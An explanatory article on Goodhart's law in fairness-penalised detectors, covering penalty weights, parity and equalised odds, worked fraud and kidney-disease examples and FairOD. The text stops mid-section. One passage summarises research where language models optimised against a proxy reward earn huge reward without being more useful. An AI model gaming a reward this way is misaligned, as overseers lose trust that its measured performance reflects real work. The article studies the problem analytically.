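# Goodhart's law and the fairness penalty: how over-optimising fairness distorts detection models

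## What is being optimised when a detector is trained with a fairness penalty?

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it. The law comes from monetary policy and has become a common warning in machine learning, where training consists of optimising a measure. It applies with some force to detectors, which are models that score cases and flag the high-scoring ones for action, such as a fraud investigation or a medical test. Developers often train a detector on an objective with two terms. The first rewards fit to the data, and the second, the fairness penalty, grows with a measured difference between groups of people. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much that difference counts. Raising λ usually shrinks the measured difference, but this does not guarantee that the detector becomes fairer or remains good at detecting.

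Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort fairness methods by when they act. Some alter the data before training, some change the training objective, and some adjust the model's outputs afterwards. A fairness penalty changes the objective, which gives developers direct control over what the model is trained to optimise, so it matters a good deal what the objective contains.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

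A detector gives each person a score and flags those whose score exceeds a threshold, *t*. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases and also flags more people who are not cases.

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, predicted which high-risk patients would progress to end-stage renal disease, which requires dialysis or a transplant. They set a low threshold, flagging anyone with a predicted probability above 0.15, because they judged a missed patient to be worse than a false alarm. Of 67,901 patients, 2,817 developed the disease. Without a fairness penalty, the detector caught 37% of them and correctly left 97% of the rest unflagged. Other detectors flag a fixed number of cases. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024), for example, ranks all cases and flags the top *k*, so each extra flag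 in one group leaves one fewer for the others.

Comparing flags with the truth gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. Here they are for an invented detector and two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 500 |
| True cases flagged (true positives) | 160 | 30 |
| True cases missed (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Others flagged (false positives) | 80 | 45 |
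| Others left alone (true negatives) | 720 | 405 |
| Base rate (true cases ÷ people) | 20% | 10% |
| Flag rate (flags ÷ people) | 24% | 15% |
| True-positive rate (flagged cases ÷ cases) | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (flagged others ÷ others) | 10% | 10% |

### The objective and its two forms

In its simplest form, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L = \text{fit} + \lambda R$$

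where *R* is the fairness penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty vanishes and the developer gets an ordinary detector.

With labelled data, the usual fit term is cross-entropy. Each person in the training data adds −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] to the total, where *y* is the person's label (1 for a true case, 0 otherwise) and *p* is the predicted probability that they are a true case. A true case adds about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 but about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the total sharply.

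Often nobody knows in advance who the true cases are. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) builds an outlier detector for this situation on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short code and then rebuilds the record from the code. Its fit term is the reconstruction error, $\sum_i \lVert x_i - G(x_i) \rVert^2$, which is the squared distance between each record and its rebuilt copy, summed over all records. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual records badly, so this distance also serves as the outlier score. The score can be unfair to members of a small group, who can look unusual simply because the group is small. In the paper's simulation, the small group's flag rate rose relative to the large group's as the difference in size grew.

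Shekhar and colleagues write their objective as a weighted average, and so do many others:

$$L' = \alpha \cdot \text{fit} + (1-\alpha) \cdot R, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Dividing by α turns this into fit + ((1 − α)/α)·*R*. Dividing an objective by a positive constant does not change which model minimises it, so the two forms pose the same problem, with

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

An α of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, an α of 0.1 to λ = 9, and an α of 0.01 to λ = 99. Even steps in α are thus very uneven steps in λ, and the last hundredth before zero covers every λ above 99. (The FairOD objective also has a third term, with weight γ, which rewards keeping the ranking that an ordinary detector gives within each group. After the division its weight is γ/α, so lowering α to strengthen parity strengthens that term too.)

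Setting λ = 1 does not make fit and fairness equally important, because the two terms have different units. In FairOD the fit term is a sum over records, while the parity term is a correlation, which does not grow with the number of records. Doubling the data roughly doubles the fit term, so the same α gives the parity term about half as much relative weight. A value of λ that works on one data set is therefore a poor guide to the right value on another.

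Some developers prefer a constraint to a penalty, minimising the fit term while keeping the gap no larger than, say, five percentage points. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a 2018 result by Menon and Williamson that, for common fairness constraints, the constrained problem is equivalent to a penalised one for a suitable λ. Nakamoto and colleagues accept the equivalence but point out that a user setting a constraint chooses the largest tolerable unfairness, while a user setting a penalty chooses a rate of exchange between fairness and accuracy. That distinction seems right, and it matters in practice because people can usually say what gap they would tolerate but rarely have a view about λ.

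### Three fairness metrics on one table

A fairness metric is a formula that compares groups. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal flag rates:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid A) = P(\text{flag} \mid B)$$

The invented detector misses this by 24 − 15 = 9 percentage points. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, looks only at the true cases:

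$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{case}, A) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{case}, B)$$

Here the gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition for everyone else:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no case}, A) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no case}, B)$$

The false-positive rates match at 10%, so the detector meets the added condition. It still fails equalised odds because of the true-positive rates.

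A perfect detector would flag all 250 true cases and nobody else. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly, but it would flag 20% of one group and 10% of the other. That parity gap of 10 points is larger than the flawed detector's gap in the table. Hardt and colleagues criticised parity in general because it rules out the ideal predictor where base rates differ.

The flawed detector can also reach parity without getting any better. Flag another 45 people in group B and its flag rate rises to 24%, the same as group A's. If all 45 are false alarms, group B's false-positive rate doubles to 20% and its true-positive rate stays at 60%. Suppose instead that the developer finds ten more of group B's true cases. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so equalised odds holds, and the parity gap is still 7 points. (Missing 40 more cases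 in group A would close the equal-opportunity gap too, which is levelling down.)

None of these fairness metrics measures how well a model detects. Shekhar and colleagues note that flagging people entirely at random satisfies statistical parity, a failing known in the literature as "laziness". Hardt and colleagues note that a constant predictor, which flags everyone or no one, satisfies equalised odds. The fit term is meant to exclude such solutions, but it becomes less effective as the penalty weight λ grows.

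Which fairness metric to use is partly a moral question. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) interpret parity as the claim that the groups are on average equally deserving of the decision, whatever their members' true outcomes. They interpret equalised odds as the claim that people with the same true outcome are equally deserving, whatever their group. When base rates differ between groups, a detector can satisfy both metrics only if its flags carry no information about the true outcome.

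### Four layers between the goal and the training run

It helps to separate four things that discussions of fair detection tend to run together. The kidney detector and FairOD fill them in differently:

| Layer | Kidney detector | FairOD |
|---|---|---|
| Real goal | Find patients whose kidneys will fail, and serve each group equally well | Find people who pose a real risk, without over-policing small groups |
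| Labels and fit term | A diagnosis code or a low kidney-function result; cross-entropy | No labels; reconstruction error |
| Fairness metric | Gap in true-positive rates at the threshold | Ratio of flag rates |
| Surrogate | Gap in average predicted probability among true cases | Correlation between outlier score and group |

Each row is a proxy for something above it, and each substitution can leave something out. Labels are one example. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which researchers looked for predictors of stroke in medical records and found accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies near the top. The data recorded people who had access to care, went to a doctor, got the tests and received a billing code, rather than strokes themselves, so the model had largely learned who uses health care.

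Label errors distort the fairness metric as well as the fit term. Suppose group B in the table really has 80 cases, of which doctors have diagnosed 50, and an improved detector flags 40 of those 50. Its measured true-positive rate for group B is 80%, level with group A, but its real rate could be as low as 50% if it flags none of the 30 undiagnosed people. Weerts and colleagues distinguish between the "construct space" of people's actual characteristics, the "observed space" of recorded data, and the "decision space" of the model's predictions. A fairness penalty acts on the decision space, and a metric that relies on the recorded data cannot reveal a distortion that arose between the construct space and the observed space.

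Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, in whatever direction lowers the objective. A flag is either on or off, so a small step usually changes no flags, and the metric gives no indication of which direction to take. Developers therefore substitute a smooth surrogate for the metric. Nakamoto and colleagues replace each flag with the predicted probability. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does much the same for parity and equalised odds, averaging "soft" predictions without applying a threshold. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses squared differences between the groups' average logits, the raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities. These are different quantities, and reducing one of them to zero need not reduce the metric to zero.

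### Who chooses λ, and by what number

No data set contains the right value of λ, so developers try several values and keep one. Selecting that value by a rule amounts to a second round of optimisation.

The penalty weight λ can be chosen to meet a limit on unfairness. In one set of experiments, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* retrains the model over a grid of λ values and takes the smallest one that satisfies the fairness constraints. For comparison, it also runs a "strict" version with one large, fixed λ.

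More often the rule is a score that blends performance and fairness. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a detector for fraudulent bank-account applications, where a false positive is a legitimate person who cannot open an account. They tuned general training settings instead of a penalty weight, and scored each model on held-out validation data as α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness, with α = 0.5 by default. The models they found had 111% better fairness for a 6% drop in fraud recall (the true-positive rate). They suggest that an organisation could set α by stating how many dollars it would pay for each false positive avoided in the disadvantaged group. Failing that, they suggest that developers show stakeholders every model on the trade-off frontier and let them decide. This is good advice, but the default of 0.5 makes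 it easy to ignore. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), also about fraud, describes α = 0.5 as equal weighting of recall and a ratio of false-positive rates. In practice, this makes one percentage point of recall worth 0.01 on the ratio, and banks and applicants are unlikely to value them that way.

Without labels, even the performance half of the score has to be measured by a proxy. Shekhar and colleagues assumed that the ordinary detector's ranking within each group was accurate, and picked the settings that came closest to both equal flag rates and full agreement with that ranking.

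The kidney study has the most carefully built rule, and it repays a closer look. Nakamoto and colleagues drew random sets of weights, one λ for each of three racial and ethnic groups, and compared them by five-fold cross-validation: train on four fifths of the data, score on the remaining fifth, and rotate. The best set is the one with the lowest value of

$$\alpha\, U + (1-\alpha)\, A$$

*U* is the remaining unfairness as a share of the unpenalised detector's unfairness. *A* is the accuracy lost, on a scale from 0 (the unpenalised detector's accuracy) to 1 (an accuracy of 50%). A larger α here means more weight on fairness, the reverse of the convention in the fraud work. The effect of a given α also depends on the data. In simulations with moderately sized groups, α = 0.5 reduced accuracy by 3 points and unfairness by 8, while with small groups it reduced both by 7 points.

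The method did well on the real patients. The best models cut mean unfairness by 6 points, with less than a point of change in accuracy and slightly more true cases found. But the selection formula would rank a detector that flags nobody above these models at any α. Only about 4% of the patients developed the disease, so that detector's accuracy would be 96%, a little above the unpenalised detector's 95%. Its true-positive rate would be zero in every group, so its unfairness would also be zero. One of the rival methods tested produced a similar but less extreme result, with 96% accuracy, no measured unfairness and only 14% of true cases found. Nakamoto and colleagues rightly rejected it because it missed so many patients, but their selection formula leaves out the share of true cases found.

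### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the paper that gave the law its name. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it in 1975, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. Goodhart claimed that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Thomas and Uminsky, several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had moved steadily with it, and in most cases the relationship then broke down.

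The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Thomas and Uminsky add that training a neural network, by definition, makes a measure the target.

Goodhart's law, stated as a slogan, does not explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in fair detection.

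In regressional Goodhart, the simplest form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy value also selects for lucky noise. The kidney data include 1,434 Asian patients, of whom roughly 100 developed the disease. A held-out fifth of the data contains about 20 of those cases, so one patient changes the group's true-positive rate by about five percentage points. Averaging over the five rounds reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. A developer who compares dozens of penalty weights and keeps the one with the smallest gap should expect a larger gap on new patients.

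In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. The kidney penalty is the reference group's rate minus the other group's, so it can be negative. Lowering it reduces unfairness while the reference group's rate is higher, but lowering it below zero favours the other group. Nakamoto and colleagues note that for extremely large λ, the objective is minimised when every patient in the penalised groups gets a probability of 1 and every patient in the reference group gets 0.

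Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing its causes. A gap in flag rates may result from poor data about one group, in which case better data would narrow the gap and improve detection. Adding 45 false alarms in group B, as in the earlier example, also closes the gap but detects no additional cases.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. A vendor whose contract requires a flag-rate gap below five points has a reason to look for the easiest way to meet that limit, whatever the buyer wanted the rule to achieve. Thomas and Uminsky give a well-documented parallel from English hospitals under waiting-time targets. According to official figures, 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were.

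*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how common its extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. When extreme errors are rarer, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal. As they become more common, further optimisation first stops improving the goal and then makes it worse. A fairness penalty is over-optimised in both of these later cases, because λ has passed the point where a smaller measured gap still reflects a gain in the real goal.

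Weerts and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to fairness metrics. The gap in flag rates is a measure when an auditor computes it on a finished detector, but it becomes a target when a developer trains against it. Weerts and colleagues observe that anyone who designs a fairness algorithm this way must assume an exception to Goodhart's law, in which a fairness metric remains a good measure after it becomes a constraint. Because constraints and penalties are equivalent, training with a positive λ requires the same assumption. They consider fairness metrics a poor candidate for the exception because these metrics are particularly sensitive to the law.

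## Why can a better fairness score go with worse detection?

A small example shows why Weerts and colleagues distrust fairness metrics as targets. A fraud detector screens two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A contains 200 frauds and group B contains 100. The detector flags 200 people in A, of whom 120 are frauds, and 100 people in B, of whom 60 are frauds. In both groups, it catches 60% of the frauds, and its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is also 60%. But it flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a manager asks the developer to close the gap.

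The developer could move the thresholds until each group has 150 flags. Group A then loses its 50 weakest flags, which included 20 frauds, and group B gains 50 flags that catch ten more. With less effort, the developer could drop the same 50 flags in A and flag 50 more people in B at random. The 900 unflagged people in B include 40 frauds, so the random flags catch about two. The developer could also flag 150 random people in each group, or flag nobody.

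| | Original | Moved thresholds | Random top-up | Lottery | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in A / B | 200 / 100 | 150 / 150 | 150 / 150 | 150 / 150 | 0 / 0 |
| Frauds found in A / B | 120 / 60 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 62 | 30 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Frauds found in total | 180 | 170 | 162 | 45 | 0 |
| People wrongly flagged | 120 | 130 | 138 | 255 | 0 |
| Gap in flag rates | 10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
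| Gap in true-positive rates | 0 | 20 points | 12 points | 0 | 0 |

All four changes bring the flag-rate gap to zero, so readers who see only the gap cannot tell them apart. Adding equal opportunity or equalised odds as a second metric makes the lottery look better than the moved thresholds, even though the thresholds find almost four times as many frauds. The lottery satisfies both of these metrics as well as statistical parity, while the moved thresholds satisfy only parity.

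*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) already described this weakness of parity, giving three cases in which parity holds and the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one of them, an organisation picks the wrong members of a group out of ignorance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls parity particularly easy to game because of this weakness.

### What a very large λ does when training works

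It is tempting to conclude that a large enough λ turns any detector into a lottery. If training finds the true minimum of the objective, it does not. Let *f*\* be the best-fitting detector among those with a penalty of zero, and let *f*<sub>λ</sub> be the detector that minimises fit + λ*R*. Since *f*\* was available, the minimiser must do at least as well:

$$\text{fit}(f_\lambda) + \lambda R(f_\lambda) \le \text{fit}(f^*)$$

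If *R* is never negative, then fit(*f*<sub>λ</sub>) ≤ fit(*f*\*). A smaller fit term means a better fit, so no value of λ, however large, produces a detector that fits the data worse than the best detector with no gap. Dividing by λ also shows that the remaining penalty shrinks towards zero as λ grows. The argument fails for a penalty that can be negative, such as the one in the kidney study.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best zero-gap rule for deciding which defendants to detain before trial. They valued a rule by the violent crimes it prevents minus a fixed amount, *c*, for each person detained. With no fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose probability of violent crime is at least *c*. Under statistical parity, the best rule has a separate threshold for each group, because parity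 requires detaining the same share of each group and the most useful choice is the riskiest people in each. In the fraud example, that means moving the thresholds. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) defends parity on similar grounds, arguing that several standard criticisms, including that it allows careless selection within a group, no longer hold when usefulness is maximised subject to parity.

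The form of the penalty affects how quickly a detector gets there. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, studied an institution that maximises its benefit minus λ·*g*(Δ), where Δ is the gap in selection rates. To apply this to the fraud detector, suppose that each flag costs as much as 0.3 of a fraud, so that flagging pays above a 30% probability. Suppose also that the 50 flags dropped in A run evenly from 30% to 50%, and that the 50 added in B run evenly from 30% down to 10%. Averaging benefits over all 2,000 people gives:

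| Penalty | Gap that remains | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λΔ | 10 − 100λ points, then zero | 5 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λΔ² | 10 ÷ (1 + 2λ) points | 9.1 points | 8.3 points | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |

Montaseri and Gohari proved in general that a linear penalty reaches full parity at some finite λ, while a squared penalty only approaches it as λ grows without bound. When people's qualifications come in a few coarse steps, a small linear penalty may change nothing. Both penalties lead to the detector with moved thresholds, and raising λ from a hundred to a million would hardly change it.

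Setting α to zero in the weighted-average form of the objective, α·fit + (1 − α)·*R*, removes the fit term. Every zero-gap detector then has the same best score, including the lottery and the detector that flags nobody, and training may return any of them. At α = 0.001 (λ = 999), an exact optimiser would still choose the moved thresholds, but real training is not exact. With so little weight on fit, it may stop at a much worse detector that scores almost the same.

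### Where the damage comes from

A large λ therefore ruins a detector only when something else is also wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* distinguishes four ways a trained model can fall short. The family of models may not contain a good solution, the data may be too few or unrepresentative, training may fail to find the best model available, and the objective may misstate what the developer wanted. In fair detection, the objective combines a detection loss with a fairness penalty, and either term can misstate what the developer wanted.

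The fairness term is wrong when equal flag rates are not the goal. The fit term can also be wrong, even with perfect labels. As in the kidney study, accuracy is barely affected by missed cases. The moved thresholds classify 87% of people correctly, while the detector that flags nobody classifies 85% correctly. Biased labels make this worse, because the fit term then penalises changes that would improve detection.

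The family of models matters because moving the thresholds requires knowing who belongs to which group, and using that information may not be allowed. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), courts in the United States treat government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as presumptively suspect. A detector without access to group membership has to close the gap by giving less weight to features that differ between the groups, and some of those features may be the ones that reveal fraud. The best zero-gap detector that remains could be much worse than the one with moved thresholds, in which case the guarantee above would still hold but be of little practical use.

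*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, points out that minimising a weighted sum can miss some models on the trade-off frontier when the frontier has a dent in it. As λ rises, the chosen model jumps from one side of the dent to the other, skipping the compromises in between. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) shows that such dents are possible for equalised odds when detectors are deterministic, and that randomising between two detectors is enough to fill them in. So whether constraints and penalties are equivalent depends on the shape of the frontier. A developer who sees detection drop suddenly after a small increase in λ may have crossed a dent.

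Failed optimisation can worsen detection on its own, for instance if training collapses to a detector that gives everyone the same score.

### A price or a failure?

Moving the thresholds costs ten frauds. Whether that is a Goodhart failure depends on why the manager wanted equal flag rates.

Suppose investigations are unpleasant, and the organisation wants both groups to bear them equally. Parity is then part of the goal, so reducing the gap from 10 points to zero is a real gain, even though the detector misses ten more frauds. People can disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, but nobody has been misled. Now suppose the detector and the numbers are the same, but the organisation wanted equally suspicious people to be treated equally and adopted parity as a convenient way to check. The original detector already treated them equally, because it used one threshold of 30% for everybody.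 After the change, someone in A with a 45% probability of fraud goes unflagged while someone in B with a 15% probability is investigated. The measured gap has shrunk, but equally suspicious people are now treated less equally, which is a Goodhart failure.

With the random top-up, even an organisation that values parity for its own sake gets nothing in return for the eight extra frauds it misses, because a better detector with the same gap exists. A developer who compares models by the gap alone will not notice this waste.

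Corbett-Davies and colleagues put prices on fairness for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They fixed the share of defendants detained at 30% and compared rules that satisfy a fairness metric with the rule that prevents the most violent crime:

| Requirement | Detainees who are low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
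| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means that the safety-maximising rule would have released them. That rule has its own fairness problem, since it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues present the results as a tension between public safety and common ideas of fairness, and that tension would remain even with perfect optimisation.

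A price like this also tends to rise as the gap closes. In the fraud example, the first flags to move belong to people near the 30% threshold, so swapping them costs almost nothing. Closing the first half of the gap loses 2.5 frauds on average, and closing the second half loses 7.5. Xu proved a similar pattern for equalised odds: when a developer may randomise between detectors, each further reduction in unfairness costs at least as much as the one before. A steepening loss of detection is therefore what an honest trade-off looks like, and it is not by itself evidence of Goodhart's law. (Xu also notes that in special cases there need be no trade-off at all.)

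### Why fairness metrics pull against each other

Moving the thresholds closed one fairness gap and opened another, since the true-positive rates went from equal to 20 points apart. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from an identity that holds within any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

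Here *p* is the base rate, FPR the false-positive rate and TPR the true-positive rate. The original fraud detector has a precision and a true-positive rate of 60% in both groups. With base rates of 20% in A and 10% in B, the identity gives false-positive rates of 10% and 4.4%. Whatever the value of λ, a penalty that equalises the false-positive rates has to make either precision or the true-positive rate unequal, unless the detector makes no false accusations.

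Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported, correctly, that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk much more often than white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision meant that the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates or both had to differ.

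Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for calibration in each group, meaning that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are true cases. They also asked that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and that everyone else does too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If *u* is the average score of the frauds and *v* that of the others, the two groups in the example require

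$$0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1u + 0.9v = 0.1$$

The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and that they can all nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly holds. A developer who penalises one gap can therefore expect to lose some detection performance and some fairness of another kind.

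### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that group error rates are usually the wrong thing to equalise. In their view, a decision is fair if people with the same risk face the same standard at the decision threshold. A group's false-positive rate also reflects people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed in the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. For example, the original fraud detector applies one threshold to everyone, but its false-positive rate is still more than twice as high in group A.

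Corbett-Davies and Goel's most striking demonstration uses the Broward data. They started with risk scores that worked about equally well for black and white defendants. The AUC, which is the probability that a random true case scores above a random non-case, was 0.76 and 0.75. The false-positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. This moved many people below the detention threshold and lowered the false-positive rate. By the time the two groups' rates were equal, the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the black defendants who were still detained "simply unlucky". As with the random top-up, but this time on real data, discarding information closed a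 standard fairness gap.

Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge several of the argument's limits. It needs accurate estimates of risk, but arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. A single threshold can also hide discrimination. For example, a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who live in poor areas. In lending or education, wider social effects may justify different standards for different groups. The argument seems strong as a warning against inferring unfairness directly from an error-rate gap, but much weaker as a defence of any particular detector.

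Better prediction reduces the problem, though not for parity. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality, and Hardt and colleagues observe that their fairness criteria become easier to meet as accuracy improves.

### Does heavy-tailed error make a large λ dangerous?

The results on extreme errors that *Take Goodhart Seriously* summarises rest on a simple model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

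$$M = G + \xi$$

where *G* is the true goal and ξ is an error. They imagine a large pool of candidates, keep those with the highest *M*, and ask what happens to *G* as the selection becomes stricter. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal.

If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the selected candidates weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution with occasional enormous values, stricter selection first raises the average goal and then lowers it back to its level with no selection.

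This is because a very high *M* then almost always results from a huge error. Suppose the cut-off is *M* = 4. A candidate with *G* = 0 needs an error of at least 4 to pass, and one with *G* = 1 needs an error of at least 3. Under a power law, the larger the error candidates need, the further those who pass overshoot the cut-off on average. With the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, the worthless candidates who pass have an average *M* of about 6.7 and the excellent ones about 6, so choosing the highest *M* favours the worthless candidates. Even with a 0.99 correlation between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may not be safe.

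Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found the same divide in a setting closer to a fairness penalty. They studied language models trained to maximise a reward minus a weighted penalty for departing from the original model. With light-tailed, independent errors, weakening the penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high. With heavy-tailed errors, some models achieve enormous rewards but are no more useful than the original. In fair detection, the fairness penalty is the suspect proxy and the fit term restrains the model, so raising λ corresponds to weakening the penalty in their setting.

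The comparison has limits. A gap in flag rates must lie between 0 and 100 percentage points, so a detector can improve on the metric by at most its starting gap. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, so the power-law result does not show that a large λ must be harmful. Raising λ also differs from selecting the top scorers from a random pool, because the fit term still affects the model at every finite λ. Trying many penalty weights and keeping the one with the best score is closer to that kind of selection, but the errors there come mostly from small samples and are also bounded.

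The assumption that the metric's error is independent of the goal is a bigger worry. A lottery has a perfect parity score because it ignores the evidence, so the error is largest where detection is worst. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when the goal and the error follow linked bell curves, the link does not change the basic result, provided the goal varies more than the error. But in a heavy-tailed example where large errors go with low values of the goal, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse when the error and the goal are linked, and even a bounded error can be large enough to make a detector miss every true case.

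*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from this theory that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. This worry is reasonable for general-purpose AI, the paper's subject. But a fraud detector has a narrower purpose, and an organisation can estimate how many frauds it is missing at each λ by investigating a random sample of unflagged people.

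## What can go wrong when there are no true labels?

Investigating a random sample of unflagged people takes time and money, and many organisations begin with no investigated cases. They often use outlier detection (also called anomaly detection), which looks for records that differ from the rest, in the hope that unusual people are also risky. Without labels, the developer cannot count how many true cases the detector finds. The fit term and the score for choosing λ are then both proxies for how well the detector finds true cases, so detection can get worse while every number the developer can compute improves.

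Even without a fairness penalty, the fit term is only a loose proxy for how well the model detects outliers. Training reduces an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but an autoencoder that rebuilt every record perfectly would give everybody an outlier score of zero and detect nothing. Developers avoid this by making the autoencoder compress each record into a few numbers. FairOD's hidden layers have only two nodes each, or eight if the data have more than 100 features. Detection then depends on which records the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and the fit term doesn't measure whether those are the records that should be flagged.

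### Why outlier detectors over-flag small groups

A short code cannot describe everybody well, and the fit term counts every record's error equally. If four fifths of the records come from group A, reducing the average error in A lowers the total four times as much as the same reduction in group B. Training therefore favours patterns that are common in A. Members of B get larger errors, and so higher outlier scores, even if they are no more likely to be true cases. Shekhar and colleagues point out that deleting the group column does not solve this, because other features, such as a postcode, partly reveal the group and can also make members of the smaller group look unusual.

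In each of the six test data sets, one group was about four times as large as the other, and roughly 5% of the records in each group were true outliers. On Synth1, a simulated data set, the ordinary autoencoder flagged 2.6% of the large group and 12.8% of the small one. On a set of tweets grouped by English dialect, where the true outliers were abusive tweets, it flagged 3.7% of the tweets in the mainstream dialect and 10.2% of the tweets in African-American dialect. An organisation using this detector with a fixed number of investigators would send too many of them to the small group and too few to the large one. It might also use the investigators' findings as labels for its next detector, which would then learn from a skewed sample.

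### How FairOD works

The simple remedy is again to move the thresholds, here by flagging the top 5% of each group. Shekhar and colleagues reject this because it uses group membership at the time of the decision. FairOD uses it only during training. Its objective is

$$L' = \alpha \sum_i s_i + (1-\alpha)\,\lvert \mathrm{corr}(s, g)\rvert + \gamma \sum_{v} (1 - N_v)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the outlier score (reconstruction error) of record *i*, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. *N<sub>v</sub>* measures how well the new detector preserves the older, ordinary detector's ranking within group *v*.

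The fairness penalty is the correlation term. It is zero when the two groups have the same average score, but flags depend only on the highest scores.

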